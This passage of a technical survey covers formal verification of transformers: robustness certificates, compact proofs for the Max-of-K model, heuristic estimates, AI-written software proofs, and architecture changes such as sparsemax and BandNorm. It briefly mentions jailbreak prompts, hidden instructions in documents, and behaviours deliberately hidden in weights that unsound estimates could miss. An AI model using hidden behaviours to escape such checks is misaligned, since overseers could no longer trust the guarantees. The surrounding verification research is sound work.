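The verified text models are smaller than language models, and they are encoders that only read one sentence and return a positive or negative label. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. To certify a property of a whole answer, a verifier would have to follow every continuation that the perturbation could cause, which none of these systems does.

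### Perturbed vectors and changed words

Users and developers of language models mostly worry about rephrased requests, prompts written to get around the model's safety training, and instructions hidden in documents, rather than small changes to embeddings or pixels. Such inputs differ from the original in many words and usually in the number of tokens, so no ball around the embeddings of one sentence contains them. Even a misspelling can fall outside the ball if the tokeniser splits the misspelled word into more pieces. Liu and colleagues list variations in tokenisation among the threats that motivate their work, but their specification keeps the number of tokens fixed.

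When only one word changes, running the model with every possible replacement from the vocabulary shows whether any of them changes the label, so no certificate is needed. Shi and colleagues did this to find the nearest label-changing word. Verification becomes useful when many words can change at once.

Bonaert and colleagues used their verifier, DeepT, to certify transformers against attacks that can replace each word of a long sentence with any of its listed synonyms. Earlier certificates for word substitutions covered convolutional and recurrent networks. DeepT encloses the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a region and proves that the label stays the same for every combination of vectors in those regions. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sentences for which trying every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. DeepT's results come closest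 to a specification about language itself, but they concern sentiment labels. Each certificate also covers only the listed synonyms, not rewordings that use other synonyms or change the word order.

The shape of the region also matters. Suppose embeddings have two entries, and two synonyms differ from the original word by (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The smallest ball around the original word that contains both synonyms has an area of about 3.2, while the smallest box has an area of 0.4. The verifier has to prove the property for the whole region, so with the ball it must cover about eight times the area, nearly all of it vectors that belong to no word. The difference can be far greater with hundreds of entries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their certificates imply for language, and suggest combining their verifier with work by Casadio and colleagues, who build boxes around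 sets of meaningful inputs.

Continuous perturbations make more sense for images and sound, where small changes in the input values can represent camera or microphone noise. A certificate for every change of 1/255 per pixel covers inputs that a vision system could really receive.

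## Shorter proofs from knowing how a model works

The verifiers for whole transformers use the same bounding rules for every trained model of a given architecture, whatever method the model has learned for its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that method from the weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning such explanations into proofs. For example, if a head attends to the largest number in a list and copies it, a proof can use this fact to cover millions of lists without running the model on each.

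### The task and the specification

In the Max-of-K task, a model reads K whole numbers and must output the largest. The main experiments use four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformer has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, and it represents each token with 32 numbers. It has no feed-forward block or layer normalisation, so its only nonlinear steps are the attention scores, the softmax and the weighted sum. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points. On average, the models answered 99.92% of all lists correctly.

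The specification is a lower bound $b$ on a model's accuracy over the whole input set $X$, which contains all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ lists:

$$\frac{\text{number of lists in } X \text{ that the model answers correctly}}{64^4} \;\ge\; b .$$

This guarantee covers every possible input, whereas a robustness certificate covers only inputs near one example. But a 95% accuracy bound still allows errors on one list in twenty.

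Each proof consists of a computation and an argument. The computation takes the model's weights and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The argument shows that this bound is valid for any weights of this architecture. A person writes the argument once, but the computation must be run for each model. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

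### How the model finds the largest number

With a single layer, the output at the last position is a sum of separate parts. Apart from small effects of position, the logits, which are the output scores for the 64 possible answers, are

$$\text{logits} = \sum_j a_j\, G_{t_j} + D_{t_K} .$$

Here $t_j$ is the number at position $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight, which depends on the query and key matrices (the query-key circuit). The table $G$ has one row per number and records how attending to that number changes the 64 logits. It comes from the value and output matrices (the output-value circuit). $D$ is the contribution of the last number through the residual connection.

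Gross and colleagues found that the score rises by about 1.24 each time the key number goes up by one, almost regardless of the last number in the list. After the softmax, a number therefore receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller. The head gives the 20 about 99% of its attention in the list 20, 15, 15, 15, but only 53% in 20, 19, 19, 19, so lists like the second are harder.

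The output-value circuit copies numbers above about 6, meaning that attending to such a number raises its own logit more than any other. Only about one list in 7,000 is made up entirely of smaller numbers. The residual connection and the position effects contribute little.

### From brute force to cheaper proofs

The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million lists. This gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of the mechanism, but it takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations. Gross and colleagues found this feasible only for lists of up to four numbers.

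A much shorter proof uses the split into circuits. Let $w$ be a wrong answer. Let $g_j$ be how much attending to $t_j$ raises the logit of $w$ relative to that of the correct answer, and let $D$ now stand for the same difference in the residual part. The correct answer beats $w$ when $\sum_j a_j g_j + D$ is negative. As in Ataei's exact method for a fixed query, multiplying by the denominator of the softmax turns this into

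$$\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(g_j + D) < 0 .$$

As long as the last number and the largest number stay fixed, each position adds its own term to the sum. Consider the list 50, 12, 31, 20. Its sum is the average of the sums for 50, 12, 12, 20 and for 50, 31, 31, 20. If the model answers both lists correctly, both sums are negative for every wrong answer. Their average is then also negative, so the model must answer the original list correctly too.

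The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with up to three copies of the third number. To allow for position effects, the proof assumes the least favourable order. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an accuracy of 95.3% on average. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly lists that the models answer correctly, because when a simplified list fails the check, the proof has to count every list that depends on it as wrong.

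The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. For lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the cubic proof certifies 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $10^{21}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

To run in less than cubic time, a proof must avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The explanation of the attention pattern helps because it shows that numbers far below the largest receive almost no attention. The proof can therefore group these numbers and assign each one the most harmful effect on the logits that any member of the group has. It bounds the residual part separately, by its worst value over all possible last numbers. This proof takes about $2^{21}$ operations and certifies 70.2%.

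Bounding the parts of a sum separately can give a loose bound, which Gross and colleagues tighten by moving averages from one part to the other. For example, let $f = 10y$ and $g = -10y + z$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −1 or 1. Their sum is $z$, so its minimum is −1, but the separate minima are 0 and −11, which add up to −11. The average of $g$ over $z$ is $-10y$. Moving it into $f$ leaves $f = 0$ and $g = z$, and the separate minima now add up to −1. Without this trick, the certified accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

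| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified score table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified score table and no full matrix products for the scores | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

The simplified score table relies on the scores barely depending on the query. Every row is then nearly the same rising list of numbers, so the table is close to a rank-one matrix, the product of a single column and a single row. In principle, this reduces the computation needed to analyse the scores. But the last two proofs save little or no computation overall, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying table $G$ without multiplying out its matrices in full.

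The rank-one description fits some models' score tables better than others', and the bounds tend to be tighter where the fit is better, even among proofs of the same length. A certified bound can therefore serve as a test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes a good explanation in interpretability, treats compact proofs mainly as such tests.

### Structureless noise

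The rank-one description leaves a small remainder in the score table. The simplest way to bound it is to multiply out the matrices and inspect the result. A proof that needs less computation would remove the main component from each matrix separately, bound the small remainders, and work out how large their combined effect could be. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the certified accuracy was trivial. The 31.6% in the table needed a more careful way of combining the errors.

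They call the cause structureless noise. Nobody has recognised a pattern in the remainders, so a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The score table is a product of four matrices, and each of the three multiplications sums over 32 entries. If every entry were 1 or −1 at random, an entry of the final product would be a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms with random signs. Most of the terms would cancel, leaving a typical size of about 181. A bound that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for 32,768, which is 181 times the typical size, and each further matrix would multiply that gap by nearly six.

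Multiplying out the matrices solves the problem here because everything between the tokens and the scores is linear. In a deeper model, the softmax and the feed-forward blocks separate the matrices, so there is no single product to compute, and the excess compounds across layers as it does in other bounds on deep models. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why small errors do not add up across layers. They do not prove this, and a reason that nobody has found yet could still exist.

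Layer normalisation would probably not be the main difficulty in a one-layer version. Before the attention step, each vector depends only on a number and its position, so with 64 numbers and four positions there are 256 vectors to normalise in advance. After the attention step, the proof can ignore the division, as in any final normalisation, provided the learned shift is zero. With a second layer, the vectors entering that layer can't be normalised in advance in this way, because they are mixtures that depend on the whole list. Gross and colleagues name normalisation and feed-forward blocks as open tasks.

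### Modular addition and group operations

In a follow-up paper, *Modular Addition without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied one-layer transformers with a ReLU layer that perform modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. They looked for a bound on the feed-forward block that could be computed in time proportional to the number of weights.

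These models represent each number $a$ as an angle $\theta_a$. The explanation rests on an identity:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\cos\big(\tfrac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2} + \varphi\big)\Big)\cos(\theta_c + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each unit of the block has its own value of $\varphi$ and contributes one narrow strip of the area under the curve. The block therefore approximates the integral, and a proof can bound the approximation error without running the block on every pair of numbers. So an explanation can shorten the analysis of nonlinear units too, at least where the units follow a regular pattern.

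Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining two elements that has an identity and inverses. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross studied other groups in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), using networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Their main case is the group of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which gives 14,400 input pairs. They found that the networks approximately respect the group's symmetry. If a network were perfectly symmetric, checking one pair would be enough to verify all the others, so a proof mainly has to bound how far the network departs from symmetry.

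The resulting proof ran three times faster than brute force and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on this group. Earlier explanations of such networks, used on their own, gave no useful bound. The work is better evidence that proofs can test explanations than that they can save computation.

### Estimates in place of worst cases

Since the noise usually cancels, the simplest alternative to assuming the worst is random sampling. If a model answers 99.9% of 10,000 randomly drawn lists correctly, a standard inequality implies that its accuracy is at least 97.2%, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. This is a better bound on average accuracy than the cubic proof gives. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the accuracy of their models for longer lists.

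Sampling cannot prove a claim about every input. If the model failed on exactly one of 16.8 million lists, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.06% chance of including it. The result also applies only to the distribution the lists came from, so it does not cover a user who searches for failures instead of drawing inputs at random.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate the probability of failures too rare for ordinary sampling, using small transformers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the search. The other method fits a distribution to the model's logits and extrapolates to the rare case. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, importance sampling can badly underestimate the probability if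 the search misses a whole group of failures, and extrapolation depends on the fitted distribution holding where there are no data.

*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic estimates, which treat quantities as independent until somebody presents an argument that they are related. The estimate is then revised. For the random matrices above, such an estimate would be about 181 instead of 32,768. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach as a way around structureless noise. The estimates are not sound, because the true value can be above or below them and the probability of error may be unknown. They would also miss any relation between the small terms that nobody had noticed. This matters most when somebody has deliberately hidden a behaviour in the weights, as in the sabotaged digit classifiers of Szász and colleagues. Christiano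 and colleagues leave open whether a good general method for making such estimates exists.

### Proofs about software, written by AI

Writing proofs, meanwhile, now takes much less work. On 22 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its language model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes joint work with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. Its co-authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who are also the first two authors on the compact proofs paper. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software on large numbers of generated inputs.

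The proofs cover 239 of the entry points these tests use and average about 750,000 lines per entry point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, adds that Claude turned the existing tests into specifications and that the independent proof checker Rocq checked the proofs. Some of the bugs found had escaped testing for years. One, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. The guarantees hold for single-threaded programs in a model of one processor type and of Linux, so a mistake in that model could undermine them.

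Machine checking also makes very long proofs usable. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude, that runs to about 17 million lines in Lean. No person could read it, but Lean's checker accepted it. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens.

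### Does this help with weights?

No computer could run through every possible 64-megabyte input, yet the proofs about software exist. One reason is that programmers usually write code with a reason why each step is safe, and the proof can follow the structure of the program. If a loop fills positions 0 to $n-1$ of an array with $n$ places, the single statement that the position is always below $n$ covers every pass of the loop and every value of $n$. A transformer's weights come from training, and nobody chose them to make such a statement hold. Max-of-K models do have a statement of this kind, that larger numbers receive more attention and the head copies them, but a proof based on it can account for the remainders only by assuming the worst about them.

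A compact proof consists of an argument and a computation, and an AI system could help with the argument. Gross and colleagues had to find the mechanism, invent steps such as the averaging of lists, and prove that each computation was sound. They tried 102 strategies on their models, whereas an AI system could test many thousands. Users would not have to trust its explanations, because a wrong explanation would give a poor bound and a proof checker would reject an unsound argument. This could help considerably where a short proof exists but is hard to find. Gross and colleagues also note that any verification project requires a large fixed amount of work, which automation should reduce.

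Making proofs easier to write does less to reduce the computation they need. If no explanation of the remainders exists, the system has to assume the worst case for them or check more cases. A proof of 17 million lines is long by human standards, but brute force on lists of 20 numbers, for a model with fewer than 10,000 weights, would take about $10^{44}$ operations, a gap that easier proof writing can't close.

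Complexity theory gives another reason for caution. Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, then in every proof system some true properties of some networks have only proofs whose length grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. Even a more capable prover could not find short proofs of these properties. Nobody knows whether this problem affects trained language models. The hard cases are artificial, and the compact proofs found so far are for toy tasks with clean mathematical solutions, so neither is much evidence about a model of ordinary text.

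Another difference is whether a specification exists. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that somebody has to define how an application should behave before an AI system can prove anything about it. The open-source libraries' existing tests contained such definitions, and Max-of-K has one because the correct answer is always clear. Broad aims for language models, such as honesty, still have no such definition.

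Proofs about very large models exist, but they prove a different kind of statement. *FlashProve*, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. This is manageable for such a large model because the proof concerns one run. Proving a property of all inputs would need either a proof for each run, which is brute force again, or an argument that covers many runs at once.

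## Replacing softmax and normalisation with parts that are easier to verify

Engineers can also change the model itself so that a proof involves fewer difficult operations. Shi and colleagues trained classifiers whose normalisation does not use division. In the preprint *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, the independent researcher Somani (2026) goes further and replaces the softmax, layer normalisation and the feed-forward unit in a language model the size of GPT-2 small.

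Such changes can make a language model worse at predicting text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. An increase of 0.1 means the correct token gets about 10% less probability on (geometric) average.

### Sparsemax

Sparsemax turns scores into attention weights without exponentials. It returns the list of weights closest to the list of scores, among all lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to one:

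$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{a} \lVert a - s \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_j \ge 0, \;\; \sum_j a_j = 1 .$$

The solution subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, so $a_j = \max(0, s_j - \tau)$. The threshold is the only value that makes the weights add up to 1.

With two scores, $t$ and 0, the first weight is

$$a_1 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \le -1, \\ (t+1)/2 & \text{if } -1 \le t \le 1, \\ 1 & \text{if } t \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

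Scores of 0.5 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 0.62 and 0.38 for the softmax. Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of exactly 1 and 0, while the softmax gives the second token a weight of 0.12.

The formula has three linear pieces. In general, there is one piece for each set of tokens that can receive nonzero attention, because the threshold $\tau$ is a linear function of the scores once that set is known. Twenty tokens allow 1,048,575 such sets. A solver doesn't have to list them, because sparsemax can be written as one ReLU per token, $a_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_j - \tau)$, and one linear equation, $\sum_j a_j = 1$. Existing methods for ReLU networks can handle both.

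The rest of the attention layer is still not piecewise linear. Suppose a token $x$ in [−1, 1] attends to itself and to a token at zero, and its query, key and value all copy $x$. The scores are $x^2$ and 0, the first weight is $(x^2+1)/2$, and the head's output is

$$\frac{x^2 + 1}{2} \cdot x = \frac{x^3 + x}{2} .$$

The query-key product has degree two, and multiplying the weight by the value raises the degree to three. Sparsemax thus replaces a problem with exponentials with one involving polynomials, which Tarski's method can decide in principle. The problem remains hard in the worst case, because Ataei's hardness proof also applies to sparsemax.

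Sparsemax can also make a model more sensitive. With two scores, a change in the difference between them changes the first weight by up to half as much, compared with at most a quarter as much for softmax. If both scores lie in [0, 1], a sparsemax weight can take any value from 0 to 1, while a softmax weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73.

### Exact verification of a lane-departure model

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng et al., 2022) uses sparsemax to verify small transformers exactly. The models receive ten successive measurements of a car's movement and surroundings, each made up of 14 numbers, and predict whether the car is about to leave its lane and in which direction. The verifier searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the predicted direction wrong.

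The verified transformer has one layer, two attention heads with four entries per query and key, and about 1,600 neurons. Its normalisation is the linear variant used by Shi and colleagues. Liao and colleagues wrote the model as a mixed-integer problem with quadratic constraints and gave it to the Gurobi solver. The problem has about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic ones and 2,500 binary variables. Many of the binary variables come from sorting the scores, which takes 100 variables for each row of ten scores. The ReLU form above would need only ten variables per row.

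Only the last of the ten measurements could change, which makes most of the scores simple. Of the 100 scores in each head, 81 are constant, 18 are linear, and only the last token's score with itself is quadratic. Even so, the plain encoding took an average of 2,367 seconds on five test inputs, and some runs reached the time limit of about an hour. Tighter bounds on the sparsemax weights and a search that starts with the smallest perturbations reduced the average to 223 seconds.

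Sparsemax did not noticeably reduce accuracy on this task. The one-layer model with linear normalisation classified 98.3% of cases correctly, compared with 98.0% for its softmax counterpart, and the two-layer models differed by about 0.1 percentage points.

Transformers compared less well with ordinary feed-forward networks in exact verification than in accuracy. Liao and colleagues trained five networks of each type, all of similar size, and tested each on 20 inputs. At a radius of 0.01, they proved the feed-forward networks robust in all 100 tests, but the transformers in only 69. Because the method is exact, loose bounds cannot explain the difference. The steepness of sparsemax may partly explain it, but Liao and colleagues did not verify a softmax model for comparison. Rezazadeh and Davoodi point out that the method does not cover standard softmax attention, and Liao and colleagues call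 it an interim solution.

### Hard attention

With hard attention, the output is simply the value of the token with the highest score. A solver can express the choice with one switch $b_j$ per token. Exactly one switch is 1, the others are 0, and $M$ is a number larger than any difference that can occur:

$$s_j \ge s_m - M(1 - b_j) \;\text{ for all } m, \qquad -M(1-b_j) \le o - v_j \le M(1-b_j), \qquad \sum_j b_j = 1 .$$

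These constraints are all linear in the scores $s$, the values $v$ and the output $o$, so the product of weights and values disappears. The query-key product remains inside the scores, unless the input set is a finite list for which the verifier can compute the scores in advance.

Hard attention's output jumps when a different token becomes the highest-scoring one. If two tokens have scores of 0.001 and 0 and values of 1 and −1, lowering the first score by 0.002 changes the output from 1 to −1. Hard attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant, even on a bounded input set. It is also difficult to train, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the selected token unchanged and gives gradient descent no signal. Somani suggests hard selection for future work but gives no figures for its effect on loss.

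### Distance-based attention

Distance-based attention keeps the softmax but uses a score that falls as the query and key move apart:

$$s_{ij} = -\lVert W x_i - W x_j \rVert^2 .$$

This gives attention a global Lipschitz constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved. The earlier example with three tokens at 0, $c$ and $-c$ shows why. With one-entry tokens and $W = 1$, the derivative of the output at the token at zero, with respect to that token, is

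$$\frac{1 + 4c^2 e^{-c^2}}{1 + 2e^{-c^2}} .$$

This never exceeds about 1.65. For $c = 10$ it is almost exactly 1, compared with 67 for the dot product, because the attention to a distant token shrinks much faster than its value grows.

Because the query and key must share the matrix $W$, every token's score with itself is zero, the highest possible score, so no token can attend more to another position than to itself. The Max-of-K head, which has to attend to the largest number wherever it stands, would be impossible. Certificates based on Lipschitz constants benefit, but an exact solver gains little, since a squared distance contains the same kind of products as a dot product.

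### Removing normalisation after training

Normalisation mainly helps during training, so one option is to train with it and then take it out. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant $\bar\sigma$, its average over a batch of text:

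$$z_c \;\mapsto\; \gamma_c \, \frac{z_c - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta_c .$$

This map is linear and can be merged into the next weight matrix. For GPT-2 small, this removes all 1,538 relaxations per normalised token. The constant is part of the model that runs, unlike a scale frozen only for the calculation, so a proof applies to that model, though not to the original GPT-2.

Removing all the normalisation layers at once ruins the model, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time, starting with those before the feed-forward blocks, and trained the model for a while after each step. They also added a penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar across positions. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The middle column shows a control model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation.

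| Model | Original | Further training, normalisation kept | Normalisation removed | Cost against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Without the control, removal would seem to improve every model, because the extra training itself lowers the loss. Longer training did not close the remaining gap.

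The averages also hide rare failures. Removing normalisation raised GPT-2 XL's average loss on The Pile, a more varied collection of text, from 2.44 to 130, but raised the median only from 1.01 to 1.09. Baroni and colleagues attribute this to a few sequences on which the model is extremely overconfident. When they filtered out text with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the increase in average loss fell to 0.025. All the models without normalisation were overconfident to some degree. The original version of the paper concluded that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a later abstract, Baroni and colleagues state only that it is not essential for comparable performance. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, especially if worst cases matter.

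Removing layer normalisation also creates work for the verifier. The vectors that enter attention no longer have a length limit of $\sqrt{d}$, so the verifier has to derive a limit from the weights and the input set.

### Elementwise substitutes

A substitute that acts on each entry separately can keep a cap without computing a mean or a variance. Dynamic Tanh, from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaces layer normalisation with

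$$\mathrm{DyT}(z)_c = \gamma_c \tanh(\alpha z_c) + \beta_c ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number shared by all entries. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues chose it after plotting the inputs and outputs of normalisation layers in trained models, which often formed a similar curve.

This is a clear improvement for bound propagation. Each output depends on only one input and increases with it (if $\gamma_c$ is positive), so the ends of the input range give the exact ends of the output range. Without $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the first output for the vector $(t, -t)$, with $t$ in [1, 2] and $\alpha = 0.5$, lies in [0.46, 0.76]. Both ends are attainable, unlike those of the interval [0.5, 2] for layer normalisation. The slope is at most $\alpha$, compared with up to 316 for layer normalisation.

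Exact solvers, by contrast, lose something, because layer normalisation needs only polynomial constraints and tanh brings in exponentials.

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA language models with Dynamic Tanh at 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens each. The final training loss was 0.01 higher than with root-mean-square normalisation for the two smaller models and the same, to two decimals, for the two larger ones. Average scores on 15 tasks were also the same. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) proposes a successor, $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, which has a similar S-shape and reportedly outperforms both layer normalisation and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. A verifier could treat it the same way as Dynamic Tanh.

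Somani's Dynamic Tanh variant diverged during training at the scale of GPT-2 small, which Somani attributes to a lack of centring and scale control. Zhu and colleagues added a learned scaling factor after the embeddings in their language models and adjusted the initial value of $\alpha$, which may explain their better results. Somani also tried a piecewise linear substitute that clips large entries. It would suit an exact solver better and trained stably, but its error was high.

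### Signed L1 BandNorm

Somani's best piecewise linear replacement, Signed L1 BandNorm, controls the total size of a vector without dividing by it. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean from every entry.
2. Separate the positive entries from the negative ones and add up the absolute values on each side.
3. If a total is above an upper limit, subtract one threshold from all entries on that side and set those that fall below zero to zero, as in sparsemax. If the total is below a lower limit, raise the nonzero entries by a bounded amount.
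4. Recombine the two sides, subtract the mean again, and apply a learned scale and shift.

For example, with an upper limit of 2 on each side, BandNorm turns the vector (3, 1, −4) into (2, 0, −2). Layer normalisation would return about (1.02, 0.34, −1.36), which preserves the 3 to 1 ratio between the first two entries. BandNorm does not preserve such ratios, but it needs no squares, square roots or division by a varying quantity.

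Somani trained models the size of GPT-2 small to measure how much each replacement reduced performance. The feed-forward block in the last three rows uses LeakyReLU, a version of ReLU with a small slope instead of a zero slope for negative inputs.

| Model | Loss on OpenWebText | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 3.1340 | – |
| Sparsemax only | 3.1973 | +0.0633 |
| BandNorm only | 3.3180 | +0.1840 |
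| BandNorm, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.3300 | +0.1960 |
| Layer normalisation, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | +0.0629 |
| No normalisation, sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.2056 | +0.0716 |

BandNorm accounts for most of the drop in performance in the full combination. The variants ranked in the same order on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, where perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 52.98 to 55.72 with sparsemax, 61.89 with BandNorm and 62.11 with the full combination.

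The last two rows show a less demanding approach. Somani trained a model with layer normalisation, then gradually replaced each standard deviation with a constant over 1.31 billion tokens of training. This added only 0.0087 to the loss. The resulting model contains no softmax or normalisation, and its only operations that are not piecewise linear are the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values.

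Removing normalisation also made proofs easier in matched small models that had to close a quotation or a bracket with the right symbol. Each task had 128 possible inputs. One specification required the model to choose the same symbol when every entry of the final vector, just before the last normalisation and the output step, changes by up to $\epsilon$.

For BandNorm, Somani's verifier must first show that the whole perturbation set stays on one linear piece, and then that the model's choice cannot change there. In a retrained BandNorm model, exactly half the inputs of each task lay close to the edge of a piece, so the verifier returned "unknown" for them, although it found no perturbation that changed the choice. The failure may therefore come from the verifier, which could in principle split the set at the edge and check both sides, as in the two-unit network.

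The matched model without normalisation needs no such step, and the verifier proved it robust. Its output scores are linear in the final vector $r$. If $w$ is the difference between the output weights of the correct symbol and those of its rival, the choice survives exactly when

$$w^\top r > \epsilon \sum_c |w_c| .$$

With $w = (2, -1)$ and $r = (1, 0.5)$, the left side is 1.5 and the sum is 3, so the choice is safe for every $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The result is exact, but the perturbation enters after all the attention layers, so it does not test any of their products.

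### Training with a Lipschitz bound

Another option is to limit how much the whole model's output can change when its input changes. Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation, limited the weight matrices and changed two other parts of the transformer.

- They divided the query-key products by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. With this scaling, attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its inputs stay within a unit length.
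- They replaced the residual sum with a weighted average, $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{block}(x)$, for a model with $N$ layers. With an ordinary sum, a block with constant 1 can double the bound, which gives a factor of 4,096 after twelve such steps. The average keeps it at 1.

The method worked well on a small scale. A three-layer model trained on Shakespeare's works had a bound below 2 and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. The method worked much less well for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

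| Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

Matching the ordinary model also took four times as much training text. Even if the best answer scored 10 points above the next best, a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ would certify perturbations of at most about $10^{-263}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that progress may need a different architecture or something other than a global Lipschitz bound.

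### Do the results hold for larger models?

Most of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Somani's language models are the size of GPT-2 small, and even GPT-2 XL has only about one seven-hundredth of the parameters of Kimi K2. Dynamic Tanh was tested in a 70-billion-parameter model, but that model was trained on only 200 billion tokens, or about three per parameter, which is far less than developers normally use. Nobody has measured how much any of these replacements would reduce a frontier model's performance, and the reduction could be larger than it was in these tests.

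Proponents can reply that developers need not train a frontier model with the replacement from the start. Baroni and colleagues found that the amount of text needed to remove normalisation grows more slowly than the number of parameters, although the larger models needed expensive tuning of the procedure. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* that additional training can cut attention to about 0.4% of its connections while keeping the original loss, in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They did not use sparsemax or prove anything about the models, but if the removed connections are exactly zero for every input in a set, a verifier has far fewer products to bound.

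A second reply is that a verifiable model can be useful without being a frontier model. The research post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* concedes that training models with mostly zero weights is so expensive that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. Its authors hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at GPT-3's level, and to learn from it how such models work. Somani's goal is also narrower than verifying a whole language model, since the specifications concern circuits for single tasks.

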